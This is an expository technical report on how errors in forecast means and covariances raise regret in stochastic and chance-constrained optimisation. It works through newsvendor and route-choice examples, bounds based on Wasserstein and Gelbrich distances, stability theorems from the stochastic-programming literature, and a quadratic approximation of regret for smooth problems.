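# How errors in predicted means and covariances affect the regret of stochastic and chance-constrained optimisation

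## Forecasts, decisions and how regret is measured

Stochastic optimisation deals with choices that must be made before the outcome is known. A shop orders stock before customers arrive, and an investor buys shares before learning what they will return. Both rely on a forecast. When the forecast is a probability distribution, it is often summarised by a mean and a covariance matrix, either of which can be wrong. How much the error worsens the decision depends on the decision problem as much as on the size of the error.

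The mean of an uncertain quantity is its average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and is positive if they tend to be high together. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix of several quantities has their variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere.

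Covariances matter when a cost depends on a total, because a forecast with the right variances but the wrong correlation still gets the total's standard deviation wrong. For example, if two shops each face demand with a standard deviation of 20, their combined demand has a standard deviation of 28.3 when the two demands are uncorrelated and 34.6 when the correlation is 0.5.

A mean and a covariance matrix fully determine a Gaussian (normal) distribution, but other distributions with the same mean and covariance can have different shapes. An uncertain quantity falls below its 90% quantile with probability 90%. In a Gaussian distribution, this quantile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

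### Stochastic programmes and chance constraints

Let x be the decision, X the set of decisions open to the decision-maker, ξ the uncertain quantities and c(x, ξ) the cost. A stochastic programme is the problem

minimise C(x) = E[c(x, ξ)] over all x in X,

where E denotes the average under the true distribution P of ξ. Shapiro (2009), in *Stochastic Programming*, sets this beside the robust approach, in which the decision-maker minimises the worst cost over a set of possible outcomes and needs no probabilities. Minimising an average makes most sense, on Shapiro's account, when the same kind of decision comes round again and again and past data can supply the distribution.

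Sometimes an average is not protection enough. An investor who maximises expected wealth and nothing else puts everything into the one asset with the highest mean return, however risky it is. Shapiro's lectures therefore add a requirement that the probability of losing more than a given amount stay below a chosen level. This is a chance constraint, and its general form is

Prob( g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α.

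Here g(x, ξ) is positive when the decision x violates the limit, and α is the tolerated probability of a violation, for instance 5%. For Gaussian quantities, the constraint reduces to a margin whose size in standard deviations is set by α, so the covariance matrix enters the problem even when the cost depends only on means.

### The plug-in decision and its regret

Nobody knows P. The decision-maker has a forecast distribution P̂ instead, and the usual practice is to solve the problem as though P̂ were exactly right. With Ĉ(x) for the expected cost under the forecast, the plug-in decision x̂ minimises Ĉ over X, while the best decision x* minimises C. The regret of the forecast is

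regret = C(x̂) − C(x*).

Both terms in the regret use the true distribution, so the forecast affects regret only through the decision x̂. Regret is never negative if x̂ is feasible, and it is zero whenever x̂ performs as well as x*, however bad the forecast is.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, define regret this way, give "optimality gap" and "excess risk" as synonyms, and call the plug-in procedure "estimate-then-optimize". Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, studies when an agent that has only the forecast can do no better than this procedure. The answer depends on calibration, which means that on the occasions when the forecaster issues a given distribution, outcomes follow that distribution.

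The inventory literature has long used regret under another name. Yue, Chen and Wang (2006), in *Expected Value of Distribution Information for the Newsvendor Problem*, treat it as the value of learning the distribution of demand. This describes it well, because the benchmark is a person who knows the distribution but not the outcome. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, object that the difference in cost is hard to interpret on its own. For example, a regret of $100 may be half of the lowest attainable cost in one problem, while a regret of $200 is only a tenth of it in another. They prefer the ratio C(x̂)/C(x*). Where a problem has a natural cost level, it is worth giving both the difference and the ratio.

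### Regret and the perfect-information gap

A different benchmark is a person who decides after seeing the outcome. The distance between that person and the best advance decision is the perfect-information gap:

gap = C(x*) − E[ min over x of c(x, ξ) ].

In this formula, the gap depends only on the problem and the true distribution, so even a perfect forecast would not change it.

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a choice between two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 60 minutes with probability 0.1, say because of a railway crossing. B averages 24 minutes, so a traveller who knows these odds takes B and has zero regret. A traveller who could see the crossing before setting out would switch to A on days when B would take 60 minutes, and would average 21 minutes,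 3 fewer than the first traveller.

The perfect-information gap can be much larger than the regret. Suppose that each morning exactly one of two roads is blocked, with equal odds, and that a trip takes 20 minutes on the clear road and 60 on the blocked one. A driver who knows the odds exactly averages 40 minutes on either road, but would average 20 by knowing in advance which road was clear. The perfect-information gap is therefore 20 minutes, half the average travel time, while the regret is zero. Checking which road is blocked before leaving would shorten this driver's average trip, but a better estimate of the odds would not.

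In the first example, Route B is the better choice as long as the probability of delay is below 25%, so an error in the forecast leads to the wrong choice only if the forecast and the true probability fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

| Forecast probability of delay | Route taken | True average time | Regret | Gap | Average loss against hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | B | 24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
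| 0% | B | 24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 30% | A | 30 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The forecast of 0% causes no regret, even though it gets both moments wrong. It gives route B a mean of 20 minutes and no variance, but the true mean is 24 minutes and the true standard deviation is 12. Medical decisions can have the same structure. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), a clinician estimates the probability of an event and acts as if the estimate were correct, choosing one treatment if it is below a threshold and another if it is above.

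The last column of the table is always the sum of the two before it. Recent papers confusingly use "regret" for all three quantities. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, uses it for the expected value of perfect information, which is the gap. In one example, a buyer chooses a quantity between 0 and 1 at a price spread evenly between −2 and 1. The buyer knows the mean price is −0.5 and correctly takes the full quantity, but "regret" in Aldridge's sense is still 1/6, the expected saving from not buying when the price is positive. For a cost of the form pz + λz²/2, with an uncertain price p and a freely chosen quantity z, Aldridge's result gives a gap equal to the variance of p divided by 2λ. Doubling the true variance therefore doubles the gap, even when the forecast is correct.

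Mandi and colleagues define regret as the loss relative to the best decision in hindsight, calculated for each outcome. In *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) start from the same definition but split the average regret into the lowest level that any decision based on the available data can reach and the excess above it. This report uses "regret" to mean that excess.

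The choice of definition does not affect how forecasts rank by average performance, because the gap between the definitions is the same for every forecast. It does affect percentage improvements. A forecaster who corrects the 30% in the table to 10% removes all of the regret but only two thirds of the loss against hindsight. The choice also matters when performance is judged by the worst cases instead of the average. Mandi and colleagues look at the worst tenth of cases, where the loss against hindsight is 30 minutes on route B and at most 10 on route A. Route A is better by that criterion, although a traveller with a perfect forecast who cared about the average would take B.

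### The stock-ordering problem

In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before demand is known. Suppose demand D is Gaussian with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, each unit of unmet demand costs 9, and each unit left over costs 1. A Gaussian demand can be negative, but with these numbers the chance is below one in three million.

The best order follows from considering one more unit. Let F(x) be the probability that demand is at most x. An extra unit beyond x saves 9 if demand exceeds x, which has probability 1 − F(x), and costs 1 otherwise. The seller should go on adding units while 9(1 − F(x)) is larger than F(x), and stop when the two are equal:

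F(x*) = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

The rule is to order the 90% quantile of demand. With other prices the quantile is the cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of the two unit costs, the form in which Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012), in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, state it. For the Gaussian demand above,

x* = 100 + 1.2816 × 20 ≈ 125.6.

The expected cost depends on the expected shortage, which is σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]. Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the order exceeds the mean, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Determination of Expected Profit for Newsboy for Uniform Demand* gives this formula. At z = 1.2816 the expected shortage is 0.95 units. The expected surplus is larger by the 25.6 units that the seller orders above the mean, so it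 is about 26.6 units. The expected cost is 9 × 0.95 + 26.6, or about 35.1.

That 35.1 is entirely perfect-information gap. A seller with a perfect forecast has no regret but still pays 35.1 on average. Knowing demand in advance would reduce this cost to zero, because the seller would order exactly the amount demanded.

For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂, the plug-in order is μ̂ + 1.2816σ̂. A seller who predicts the mean correctly but ignores the uncertainty (σ̂ = 0) orders 100. The true expected cost is then 79.8 and the regret is 44.7, more than the optimal cost. The same mistake can be nearly harmless when the two unit costs are closer together. In an example from *Newsboy Problem* (Bricker, 2001), a missing unit costs 50 in lost profit and a surplus unit costs 30. Ordering the mean of 100 instead of the optimal 112.5 lowers expected profit from 4,062.50 to 4,000,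 or by about 1.5%.

Errors in the two moments can also cancel. A forecast with mean 112.8 and standard deviation 10 gets both moments wrong but still leads to the optimal order of 125.6, so the regret is zero. However, the expected cost under that forecast is 17.5, half the true figure. Low regret is therefore not evidence that the predicted cost is right. Rossi and colleagues make a related criticism of the standard estimation methods, which produce a single order quantity and a single estimated cost from what may be very few past observations, without indicating how far off either could be.

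Correct moments do not guarantee zero regret either, because demand may not be Gaussian. Herbert Scarf's classical rule, which Zhu and colleagues restate, gives the order that minimises the worst expected cost over all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation. For the seller here, that order is 126.7, only about one unit above the Gaussian answer. The two orders are close partly because of the numbers in this example, and the expected cost of the order can still vary considerably with the shape of the demand distribution.

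### Two ways in which a moment error does harm

In the stock-ordering problem, every order is feasible. A bad forecast leads the seller to choose a worse order, and regret measures the entire resulting loss.

With a chance constraint, a moment error can also lead to a plug-in decision that satisfies the constraint under the forecast but violates it under the true distribution. Regret is then misleading, because violating the constraint can lower the expected cost. Suppose a contract requires a seller to meet all demand with a probability of at least 95%. The smallest order that complies is the 95% quantile of demand, about 132.9 units, with an expected cost of about 37.1. A seller who underestimates the spread of demand might order 125.6 units, believing that this complies. The expected cost is then 35.1 and the regret is −2.0, but only because the order breaches the contract. The true probability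 of running short is 10%, twice what the contract allows. The violation probability therefore has to be reported alongside the cost.

The alternative is to put a price on the failure. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) does this for plans that may turn out to be infeasible, applying a prescribed rule that makes them executable once the true values are known. The cost of the corrected plan is then compared with the optimal cost, which it can never fall below. Shapiro's version of the newsvendor problem already includes such a correction, since the seller covers any shortage with a second order at a higher unit price. A single cost figure is therefore enough only if a repair exists and someone can say what it costs. The planner can usually put a price on a missed delivery, but may only be able to state how rarely a bridge collapse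 or a blackout should happen.

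## Bounds from the distance between the forecast and the true distribution

A forecast distribution can be wrong in countless ways, but the plug-in decision depends only on the expected costs that the forecast implies. Let Δ be the largest error in those costs over all feasible decisions:

Δ = max over x in X of |C(x) − Ĉ(x)|.

The regret never exceeds 2Δ. To prove this, insert the predicted costs of x̂ and x* and split the regret into three differences:

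C(x̂) − C(x*) = [C(x̂) − Ĉ(x̂)] + [Ĉ(x̂) − Ĉ(x*)] + [Ĉ(x*) − C(x*)].

Each outer bracket is an error in predicted cost, so it is at most Δ. The middle bracket is at most zero, because x̂ has the lowest predicted cost of all feasible decisions. The sum is therefore at most 2Δ. *On Quantitative Stability in Infinite-Dimensional Optimization under Uncertainty* (Hoffhues, Römisch and Surowiec, 2020) uses the same chain of inequalities as a step towards bounding the distance between x̂ and x*.

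The proof works for any cost function and any set of decisions, and no factor smaller than 2 works in general. Suppose supplier A costs 10 on average and supplier B costs 12, but the forecast puts them at 11.1 and 10.9. Both errors are 1.1. The buyer picks B and has a regret of 2, just under the bound of 2 × 1.1 = 2.2.

### Lipschitz costs and the Wasserstein distance

To get from Δ to a bound that uses only the two distributions, we need to limit how fast the cost can change with the outcome. A cost is L-Lipschitz in the outcome if, for every decision, moving the outcome by one unit changes the cost by at most L. In the stock-ordering problem, L is 9 because an extra unit of demand costs 9 when the shop has run out and saves 1 when it has stock left.

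The matching distance between distributions comes from pairing their outcomes. Take a true outcome ξ with distribution P and a forecast outcome ξ̂ with distribution P̂, and let them depend on each other in any way at all. The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance between ξ and ξ̂ that any such pairing achieves. For every pairing,

|C(x) − Ĉ(x)| = |E[c(x, ξ) − c(x, ξ̂)]| ≤ L × E‖ξ − ξ̂‖.

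The best pairing turns the right-hand side into L × W₁, which is then an upper limit on Δ. Hence

regret ≤ 2L × W₁(P, P̂).

If the forecast has the right shape and only its mean is wrong, W₁ equals the size of the mean error. Shifting every outcome by that error turns one distribution into the other. No other way of pairing their outcomes gives a smaller average distance, because that average is never less than the distance between the means.

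Some problems come very close to this bound. Suppose a trader must either buy or sell one unit of an asset whose price will rise by 5 on average. The forecast distribution has the right shape, but its mean is −0.01, so the trader sells and loses 5 on average, when buying would have gained 5. The regret is 10, and the bound, with L = 1 and W₁ = 5.01, is 10.02.

In the stock-ordering problem, by contrast, the bound is far larger than the true regret. If the seller predicts a mean of 105 instead of 100, with the right standard deviation of 20, the bound is 2 × 9 × 5 = 90, twice the regret of a seller who ignores uncertainty. The true regret is about 1.0, or about 1.2 if the forecast is 5 too low.

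The expected costs of a few possible orders explain the gap:

| Order | True expected cost | Predicted expected cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 945 | −45 |
| 100 | 79.8 | 102.3 | −22.5 |
| 125.6 (best) | 35.1 | 36.3 | −1.2 |
| 130.6 (plug-in) | 36.1 | 35.1 | +1.0 |
| 150 | 50.4 | 45.8 | +4.6 |

The Lipschitz step is tight here, because the predicted cost of ordering no stock is off by 45. But Δ is the maximum error over all orders, including this one, which no sensible seller would place. Only the errors at orders of 125.6 and 130.6 enter the regret, and they add up to 2.2. The rest of the slack comes from the middle bracket of the proof. Under the forecast, the plug-in order costs 1.2 less than the truly optimal order, and the proof replaces this saving with zero.

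A seller who is confident that both the best order and the plug-in order lie between 115 and 140 can tighten the bound by taking the maximum error over that range alone. The largest error is then 8.3, and the bound falls to about 17. This is still far above the true loss, and the bound also shrinks too slowly as the forecast improves. Halving the error in the predicted mean halves the bound but cuts the true loss by about three quarters, because near the optimum the loss is roughly proportional to the square of that error.

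### The Gelbrich distance

A forecaster who reports only a mean and a covariance matrix needs a distance that uses nothing else. The natural starting point is the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂, the square root of the smallest average squared distance between paired outcomes. It is never smaller than W₁, so the regret is also at most 2L × W₂. The Gelbrich distance G is its counterpart for moments. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Linear-Quadratic Control under Distributional Drift*, write it as

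G² = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + tr[ Σ + Σ̂ − 2(Σ̂^½ Σ Σ̂^½)^½ ].

Here μ and Σ are the true mean and covariance matrix, μ̂ and Σ̂ are the predicted ones, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The power ½ denotes the matrix square root. The trace term is the squared Bures distance between the two covariance matrices. With a single uncertain quantity the formula reduces to

G = √[(μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)²],

so an error of 5 in the standard deviation counts as much as an error of 5 in the mean.

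When the forecast covers several quantities, the Bures term also includes errors in their correlations. For example, two shops' demands might each have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, while the forecast is right except that it treats them as uncorrelated. The predicted standard deviation is then 20 in every direction, but the true one is 24.5 along the direction in which both demands rise equally and 14.1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls by the same amount. The Bures distance is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, which is 7.4. A mean error of 5 at one of the shops would contribute less.

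The 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ is never smaller than the Gelbrich distance G. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that G² is the minimum of the pairing problem when the paired outcomes need only match the means and covariances of P and P̂, not the full distributions. Loosening the requirements cannot raise the minimum. G is useful in practice because it has a formula, whereas computing W₂ can be intractable even between a continuous distribution and one with only two possible outcomes.

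The two distances are equal when both distributions are Gaussian and, as Fiechtner and Blanchet note, more generally when both belong to the same elliptical family. The density of an elliptical distribution is constant along ellipses around the mean, and it falls off from one ellipse to the next in the same way for all members of a family. Within such a family, the moments do limit the regret, which is at most 2L × G.

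Even there, the bound can be far above the actual regret. The Gaussian forecast with mean 112.8 and standard deviation 10 has no regret, but its distance from the true demand distribution is about 16 and the bound is about 290.

Outside such a family, G is only a lower bound on W₂, so a small G does not imply a small W₂, and the bound on regret needs W₂ or W₁. The same inequality is useful in robust optimisation, where a planner guards against a set of distributions. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) points out that the distributions within a given Gelbrich distance of the forecast include all those within the same 2-Wasserstein distance. If the 2-Wasserstein set contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, the Gelbrich set does too.

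### What correct moments leave open

Suppose the seller forecasts Gaussian demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, but true demand is 98 units with probability 99% and 299 units with probability 1%. The forecast mean and standard deviation are both correct, so the Gelbrich distance is zero. The best order is 98, with an expected cost of 18.1, because covering the rare surge would cost more in unsold stock than it would save. The plug-in order of 125.6 has an expected cost of 43.0, so its regret is 24.9. With Gaussian demand, a mean error of 5 caused about a twentieth of that regret.

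This is close to the worst case. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any order, a distribution with only two possible outcomes gives the largest regret among all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation. Finding the worst case therefore requires searching over only one parameter. For the costs in this example, the Gaussian order's regret can reach about 26. An order of about 120.6 minimises the largest possible regret when only the mean and standard deviation are known, but its regret can still reach about 21.

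In their example, demand has a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 122. Each unit costs $1 to order, each missing unit costs $15.20 and each surplus unit costs $10.10. Someone who knows both moments exactly and assumes Gaussian demand orders 919 units and may pay up to 36% more than the lowest attainable cost. Even the order that minimises this worst-case percentage can cost 30% more than the optimum. However, the range of plausible orders is a poor guide to the possible excess cost. If ordering a unit costs $15, almost as much as a shortage, Scarf's rule gives 222 units and the Gaussian assumption gives 606, but neither order can cost more than about 1% above the optimum.

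Scarf's rule protects against the highest expected cost, which is a different aim from protecting against the highest regret. *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993) contains a very compact proof of it. A short argument starts from the fact that the shortage (D − x)⁺, meaning D − x when that is positive and zero otherwise, equals half of |D − x| + (D − x). The average of |D − x| is at most the square root of the average of (D − x)². With u = x − μ for the distance of the order above the mean, this gives

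expected shortage ≤ ½[√(σ² + u²) − u].

Let a be the cost of a missing unit and b the cost of a surplus unit. The expected surplus exceeds the expected shortage by u, so the expected cost is at most

½(a + b)√(σ² + u²) − ½(a − b)u.

Some two-point distribution attains this limit for every u, with both outcomes equally far from the order. Setting the derivative to zero gives Scarf's order:

x = μ + (σ/2)[√(a/b) − √(b/a)].

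With a = 9 and b = 1, this is 100 + 10 × (3 − 1/3), or 126.7. The table compares it with the Gaussian order for several shortage costs, keeping the cost of a surplus unit at 1.

| Cost of a missing unit | Quantile ordered | Gaussian order | Scarf's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 113.5 | 111.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 125.6 | 126.7 |
| 19 | 95% | 132.9 | 141.3 |
| 99 | 99% | 146.5 | 198.5 |

At a shortage cost of 99, Scarf's order is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian order is 2.3 above. Scarf's order grows roughly with the square root of the shortage cost, because a distribution with a given mean and standard deviation can have much of its probability far from the mean. The Gaussian order rises very little as the shortage cost grows, because the Gaussian tail falls off so fast.

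Neither order is safe to recommend at a shortage cost of 99 without knowing more about demand. If demand is Gaussian, Scarf's order has an expected cost of about 98.5, against 53.3 for the Gaussian order. If demand follows the worst distribution for the Gaussian order, that order has an expected cost of about 252, whereas the expected cost of Scarf's order is never more than 199. To choose between them, the seller needs information about the upper tail, such as a direct estimate of the 99% quantile, rather than a better estimate of the mean or standard deviation.

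### Stability theorems for stochastic programmes

Work associated with Werner Römisch turns the simple bound into theorems for broad classes of problems. The central paper is *Quantitative Stability in Stochastic Programming* (Rachev and Römisch, 2002). When the constraints do not depend on the distribution, its "minimal information" distance is the Δ above, with the maximum taken only over a bounded neighbourhood of the optimal decisions. This restriction excludes the absurd orders in the stock example. If the set of optimal decisions is bounded and non-empty, replacing the true distribution with the forecast changes the optimal cost within that neighbourhood by at most this distance. The expected cost need not be differentiable or continuous. If the problem is convex and the distance is small, the neighbourhood also contains the plug-in decision, so the result holds for the whole problem.

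Their second main theorem bounds how far the decision moves, under an assumption about how steeply the true expected cost rises around the optimum. Suppose the cost rises by at least ρτ² at a distance τ from the optimal decisions (the growth condition). Because the regret is at most 2Δ, a plug-in decision at distance τ satisfies ρτ² ≤ 2Δ, so it lies within √(2Δ/ρ) of an optimal one. If the cost instead rises in proportion to τ, as in a newsvendor problem with discrete demand, the decision moves at most in proportion to Δ.

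Δ is rarely easy to compute, so we replace it with a standard distance that is at least as large, up to a constant. Which distance to use depends on how the cost grows with the outcome. Rachev and Römisch use the Fortet–Mourier distances ζₚ. Each is the largest difference in expected value over a class of functions whose slope may grow like the (p − 1)-th power of the outcome. With p = 1 the slopes are at most 1 and the distance equals W₁.

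They apply this to two-stage programmes, in which a planner decides first and corrects the plan once the outcome is known, as a shop does when it orders more stock to cover a shortage. If both the prices and the quantities in the correction are uncertain, the cost contains products of uncertain terms and can grow quadratically. The theorem then uses ζ₂ and requires finite second moments, a feasible correction for every outcome, and correction costs that cannot fall without limit. If only the prices or only the quantities are uncertain, finite first moments and ζ₁ are enough.

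The 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, also gives a bound for these programmes, because a multiple of it always exceeds ζ₂, but this bound can be much more pessimistic. In one of the paper's examples, the true outcome is always 0 and the approximating distribution puts a small probability on a distant value. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 and the value is 10, W₂ is 0.1 and ζ₂ is about 0.005.

Houda, in *Using Metrics in Stability of Stochastic Programming Problems*, likewise stresses that a distance can be unsuitable for a given problem. He considers the Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The two can give conflicting measures of a forecast's error. If demand is certain to be 100 and the forecast puts all the probability on 101, the Kolmogorov distance takes its highest possible value of 1, although hardly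 any decision would suffer.

Whole-number decisions in the correction stage, such as how many trucks to send, make the cost jump as the outcome varies, so limiting its slope no longer limits the error. For this case Rachev and Römisch use a stricter distance that also compares the distributions on regions with flat faces. Their bound on the change in optimal cost is proportional to this distance if the outcomes are bounded. Otherwise it depends on the distance raised to a power below 1, and that power is smaller when the outcomes have heavier tails.

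The earlier paper *Distribution sensitivity in stochastic programming* (Römisch and Schultz, 1991) uses the bounded Lipschitz distance, which compares expected values only for functions with bounded size and slope. Because these functions are bounded, the distance does not capture how far away an extreme outcome lies, so the theorem also requires a bound on higher moments. If one bound holds for the fourth moments of all the distributions, for example, the error in optimal cost grows at most in proportion to the square root of the distance. For Gaussian distributions that converge to the true one, every moment has such a bound, so the square root can be replaced by a power as close to 1 as desired.

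Römisch and Schultz also give an example in which the decision shifts in proportion to the square root of the forecast error. The outcome is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and the cost is its distance from the decision x, so the best decision is 0. The forecast moves all the probability between −0.1 and 0.1 to the nearer of those two points. The 1-Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but under the forecast every decision from −0.1 to 0.1 is optimal. A decision-maker who chooses 0.1 is off by ten times the Wasserstein distance, but the regret is 0.1² = 0.01, within a factor of two of the bound of 0.02. So a smooth problem with a unique optimum can still have a regret proportional to the Wasserstein distance if the forecast puts no probability near that optimum.

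The set of nearly optimal decisions is more stable than the set of exactly optimal ones. *Stability of ε-Approximate Solutions to Convex Stochastic Programs* (Römisch and Wets, 2007) proves this for convex problems with a bounded set of optimal decisions, without requiring a growth condition. The set of decisions whose expected cost is within ε of the lowest moves by at most a constant times Δ/ε, provided that Δ is smaller than ε and the maximum in Δ is taken over a large enough bounded region. This result suits practice because numerical solvers stop at a near-optimal decision. Stopping within ε of the predicted optimum raises the regret bound from 2Δ to 2Δ + ε.

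Comparing marginal costs, the rates at which expected cost changes with the decision, gives a sharper estimate of how far the optimal decision moves than comparing expected costs. Rachev and Römisch note that, under the growth condition, the decision moves by at most 1/ρ times the largest error in predicted marginal cost. *Quantitative stability in stochastic programming* (1994), an earlier paper with the same main title, derives a similar proportional bound for simple recourse, the class of two-stage problems that includes the newsvendor. In the example with the emptied interval, the decision can move so far because the error in marginal cost reaches 0.2, even though the error in expected cost never exceeds 0.01. When a forecast is Gaussian and its only errors are small ones in its moments, the errors in marginal cost are also small, and the decision stays close to the optimum.

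## Why regret grows with the square of the error in smooth problems

In the stock-ordering problem, halving the error in the predicted mean cut the regret by about three quarters. This is because a smooth expected cost is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from the best decision raises the cost by an amount that grows with the square of the move.

### From a moment error to a worse decision

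Suppose the forecast belongs to the right family of distributions, such as the Gaussian, and only its moments are wrong. Let the vector θ hold the true moments and θ̂ = θ + e the predicted ones, so that e is the moment error. Write C(x, θ) for the expected cost of decision x when the moments are θ. If the best decision x* lies inside the set of feasible decisions and not on its edge, the marginal cost there is zero:

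∇ₓC(x*, θ) = 0.

The plug-in decision x̂ satisfies the same first-order condition with θ̂ in place of θ. Expanding that condition around the true values gives, for a small error,

H(x̂ − x*) + Ke ≈ 0, and therefore x̂ − x* ≈ −H⁻¹Ke.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of expected cost with respect to the decision. It measures how quickly the marginal cost rises as the decision moves away from x*. K is the cross-derivative, which measures how much an error in each moment changes the marginal cost.

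The next step is to price the move. The true expected cost has no slope at x*, so its first non-zero term is the quadratic one:

regret ≈ ½(x̂ − x*)ᵀH(x̂ − x*) ≈ ½eᵀ(KᵀH⁻¹K)e.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) bases its comparison of data-driven methods on this expansion, written once in terms of the decision error and once in terms of the parameter error.

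With one decision and one uncertain moment, the regret is K²e²/(2H), so a more sharply curved cost function leads to less regret. Doubling the curvature H doubles the regret from a given shift in the decision, but it also halves the shift. Because regret depends on the square of the shift, it halves overall. A flat cost function can still produce large regret, because a small moment error can shift the decision a long way.

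If K is zero for some moment, a small error in that moment has no effect on regret to second order. This is why covariance errors are harmless for many quadratic objectives. Errors in several moments can also cancel each other. An investor choosing amounts of ten assets relies on ten means and 55 variances and covariances, but the matrix KᵀH⁻¹K has a rank of at most ten, so errors in at least 55 of the 65 independent directions add no regret to second order. These directions depend on the decision problem, so a forecaster who does not know the problem cannot tell which errors matter.

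### A bound for errors of any size

The expansion describes small errors without specifying how small they must be. The growth condition gives a bound with no such restriction. Let D(x) = C(x) − Ĉ(x) be the amount by which the forecast understates the expected cost of x. Since the plug-in decision has the lowest predicted cost,

regret ≤ D(x̂) − D(x*).

The bound of 2Δ allows these two errors to have opposite signs and the largest possible size. But when the two decisions are close, the errors are usually similar and mostly cancel.

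To limit what remains, assume that the gradient of the cost in the decision is M-Lipschitz in the outcome. In other words, moving the outcome by one unit changes the marginal cost by at most M. The pairing argument behind the Wasserstein bound then applies to marginal costs, and the slope of D is at most M × W₁. If the feasible set is convex and τ is the distance between x̂ and x*, the regret is at most M × W₁ × τ. Under the growth condition it is also at least ρτ². Combining the two gives

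τ ≤ M × W₁/ρ and regret ≤ M² × W₁²/ρ.

When the forecast and the true distribution belong to the same elliptical family, the Gelbrich distance G can replace W₁, which gives a bound that is quadratic in the errors in the mean and covariance. The bound is fairly tight in simple cases. For example, if the cost is k(x − ξ)²/2 and only the mean is wrong, the bound is four times the true regret.

The Lipschitz assumption fails in the stock-ordering problem because the marginal cost of another unit jumps between +1 and −9 as demand crosses the order quantity, so no finite M satisfies it. The same kind of jump explains why the regret in Römisch and Schultz's example with the emptied interval was proportional to the Wasserstein distance rather than its square.

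Two-stage problems with a linear second stage often have such jumps too. *Strong Convexity in Stochastic Programs with Deviation Risk Measures* (2018) considers two-stage problems with a convex quadratic first-stage cost, including some that penalise costs above a target. Its stability result bounds the shift in the optimal decisions using the square root of W₁. With bounded curvature, this guarantees that regret is at most proportional to W₁, rather than to W₁². The bound can also use a distance that compares subgradients, which play the role of marginal costs where a function has kinks, instead of the square root.

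Using the total variation distance avoids this assumption. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2025) prove that the best decisions under two distributions differ by at most 2ℓ/m times this distance, where ℓ is the most that the cost can change per unit of the decision and m is the smallest curvature of the expected cost. For Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the total variation distance is nearly proportional to the mean error when that error is small, so the regret is again at most quadratic in the error.

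The constants can make this bound useless. In the stock-ordering problem, a mean error of 5 gives a total variation distance of about 0.10. For orders between 115 and 140, the bound allows the decision to move by 66 units, which is more than the width of that range, but the decision actually moves by 5. Total variation distance is also unsuitable for a forecast that is a finite list of scenarios, because such a forecast is always at distance 1 from a continuous distribution.

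### The stock order with wrong moments

Although the cost for each demand has a kink, averaging over Gaussian demand smooths it out. The marginal expected cost of an order x is

10Φ((x − μ)/σ) − 9,

which is smooth in the order, the mean and the standard deviation. The local expansion therefore applies as long as the forecast is also Gaussian.

At the best order, z = 1.2816 and the curvature is H = 10φ(z)/σ, or about 0.088. An error of one unit in the mean changes the marginal cost by 0.088, and an error of one unit in the standard deviation changes it by 1.28 times as much. Writing e_μ and e_σ for the two errors,

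regret ≈ ½ × 0.088 × (e_μ + 1.28e_σ)².

An error of 5 in the mean raises the cost by about 1.1, or 3% of the optimal cost of 35.1. An error of 5 in the standard deviation raises it by about 1.8, or 5%.

Errors in the mean and standard deviation can reinforce or offset each other. If both are forecast 5 too high, the order is 11.4 units too large and the regret is about 5.7, nearly twice the sum of the regrets from each error alone. If the mean is 5 too high and the standard deviation 5 too low, the order is only 1.4 units too small and the regret is about 0.1. The errors cancel completely whenever e_μ = −1.28e_σ. Two forecasters with equally large moment errors can therefore cause very different losses, even though the sum of squared moment errors is the same for both.

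The approximation is good for moderate errors and poor for large ones:

| Error in the order (units) | Quadratic estimate | True regret, order too large | True regret, order too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 25.6 | 28.8 | 16.5 | 44.7 |

The curvature is proportional to the density of demand, which falls as the order rises above the mean, so ordering too much causes less regret than ordering too little by the same amount. The last row includes the seller who ignores uncertainty and orders 100. The quadratic estimate understates that seller's regret by more than a third.

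For Gaussian demand, the result has a simple form that covers all unit costs. The optimal cost is (a + b)φ(z)σ, where a is the cost of a missing unit and b the cost of a surplus unit. Dividing the regret by this gives

regret / optimal cost ≈ ½ × (error in the order / σ)².

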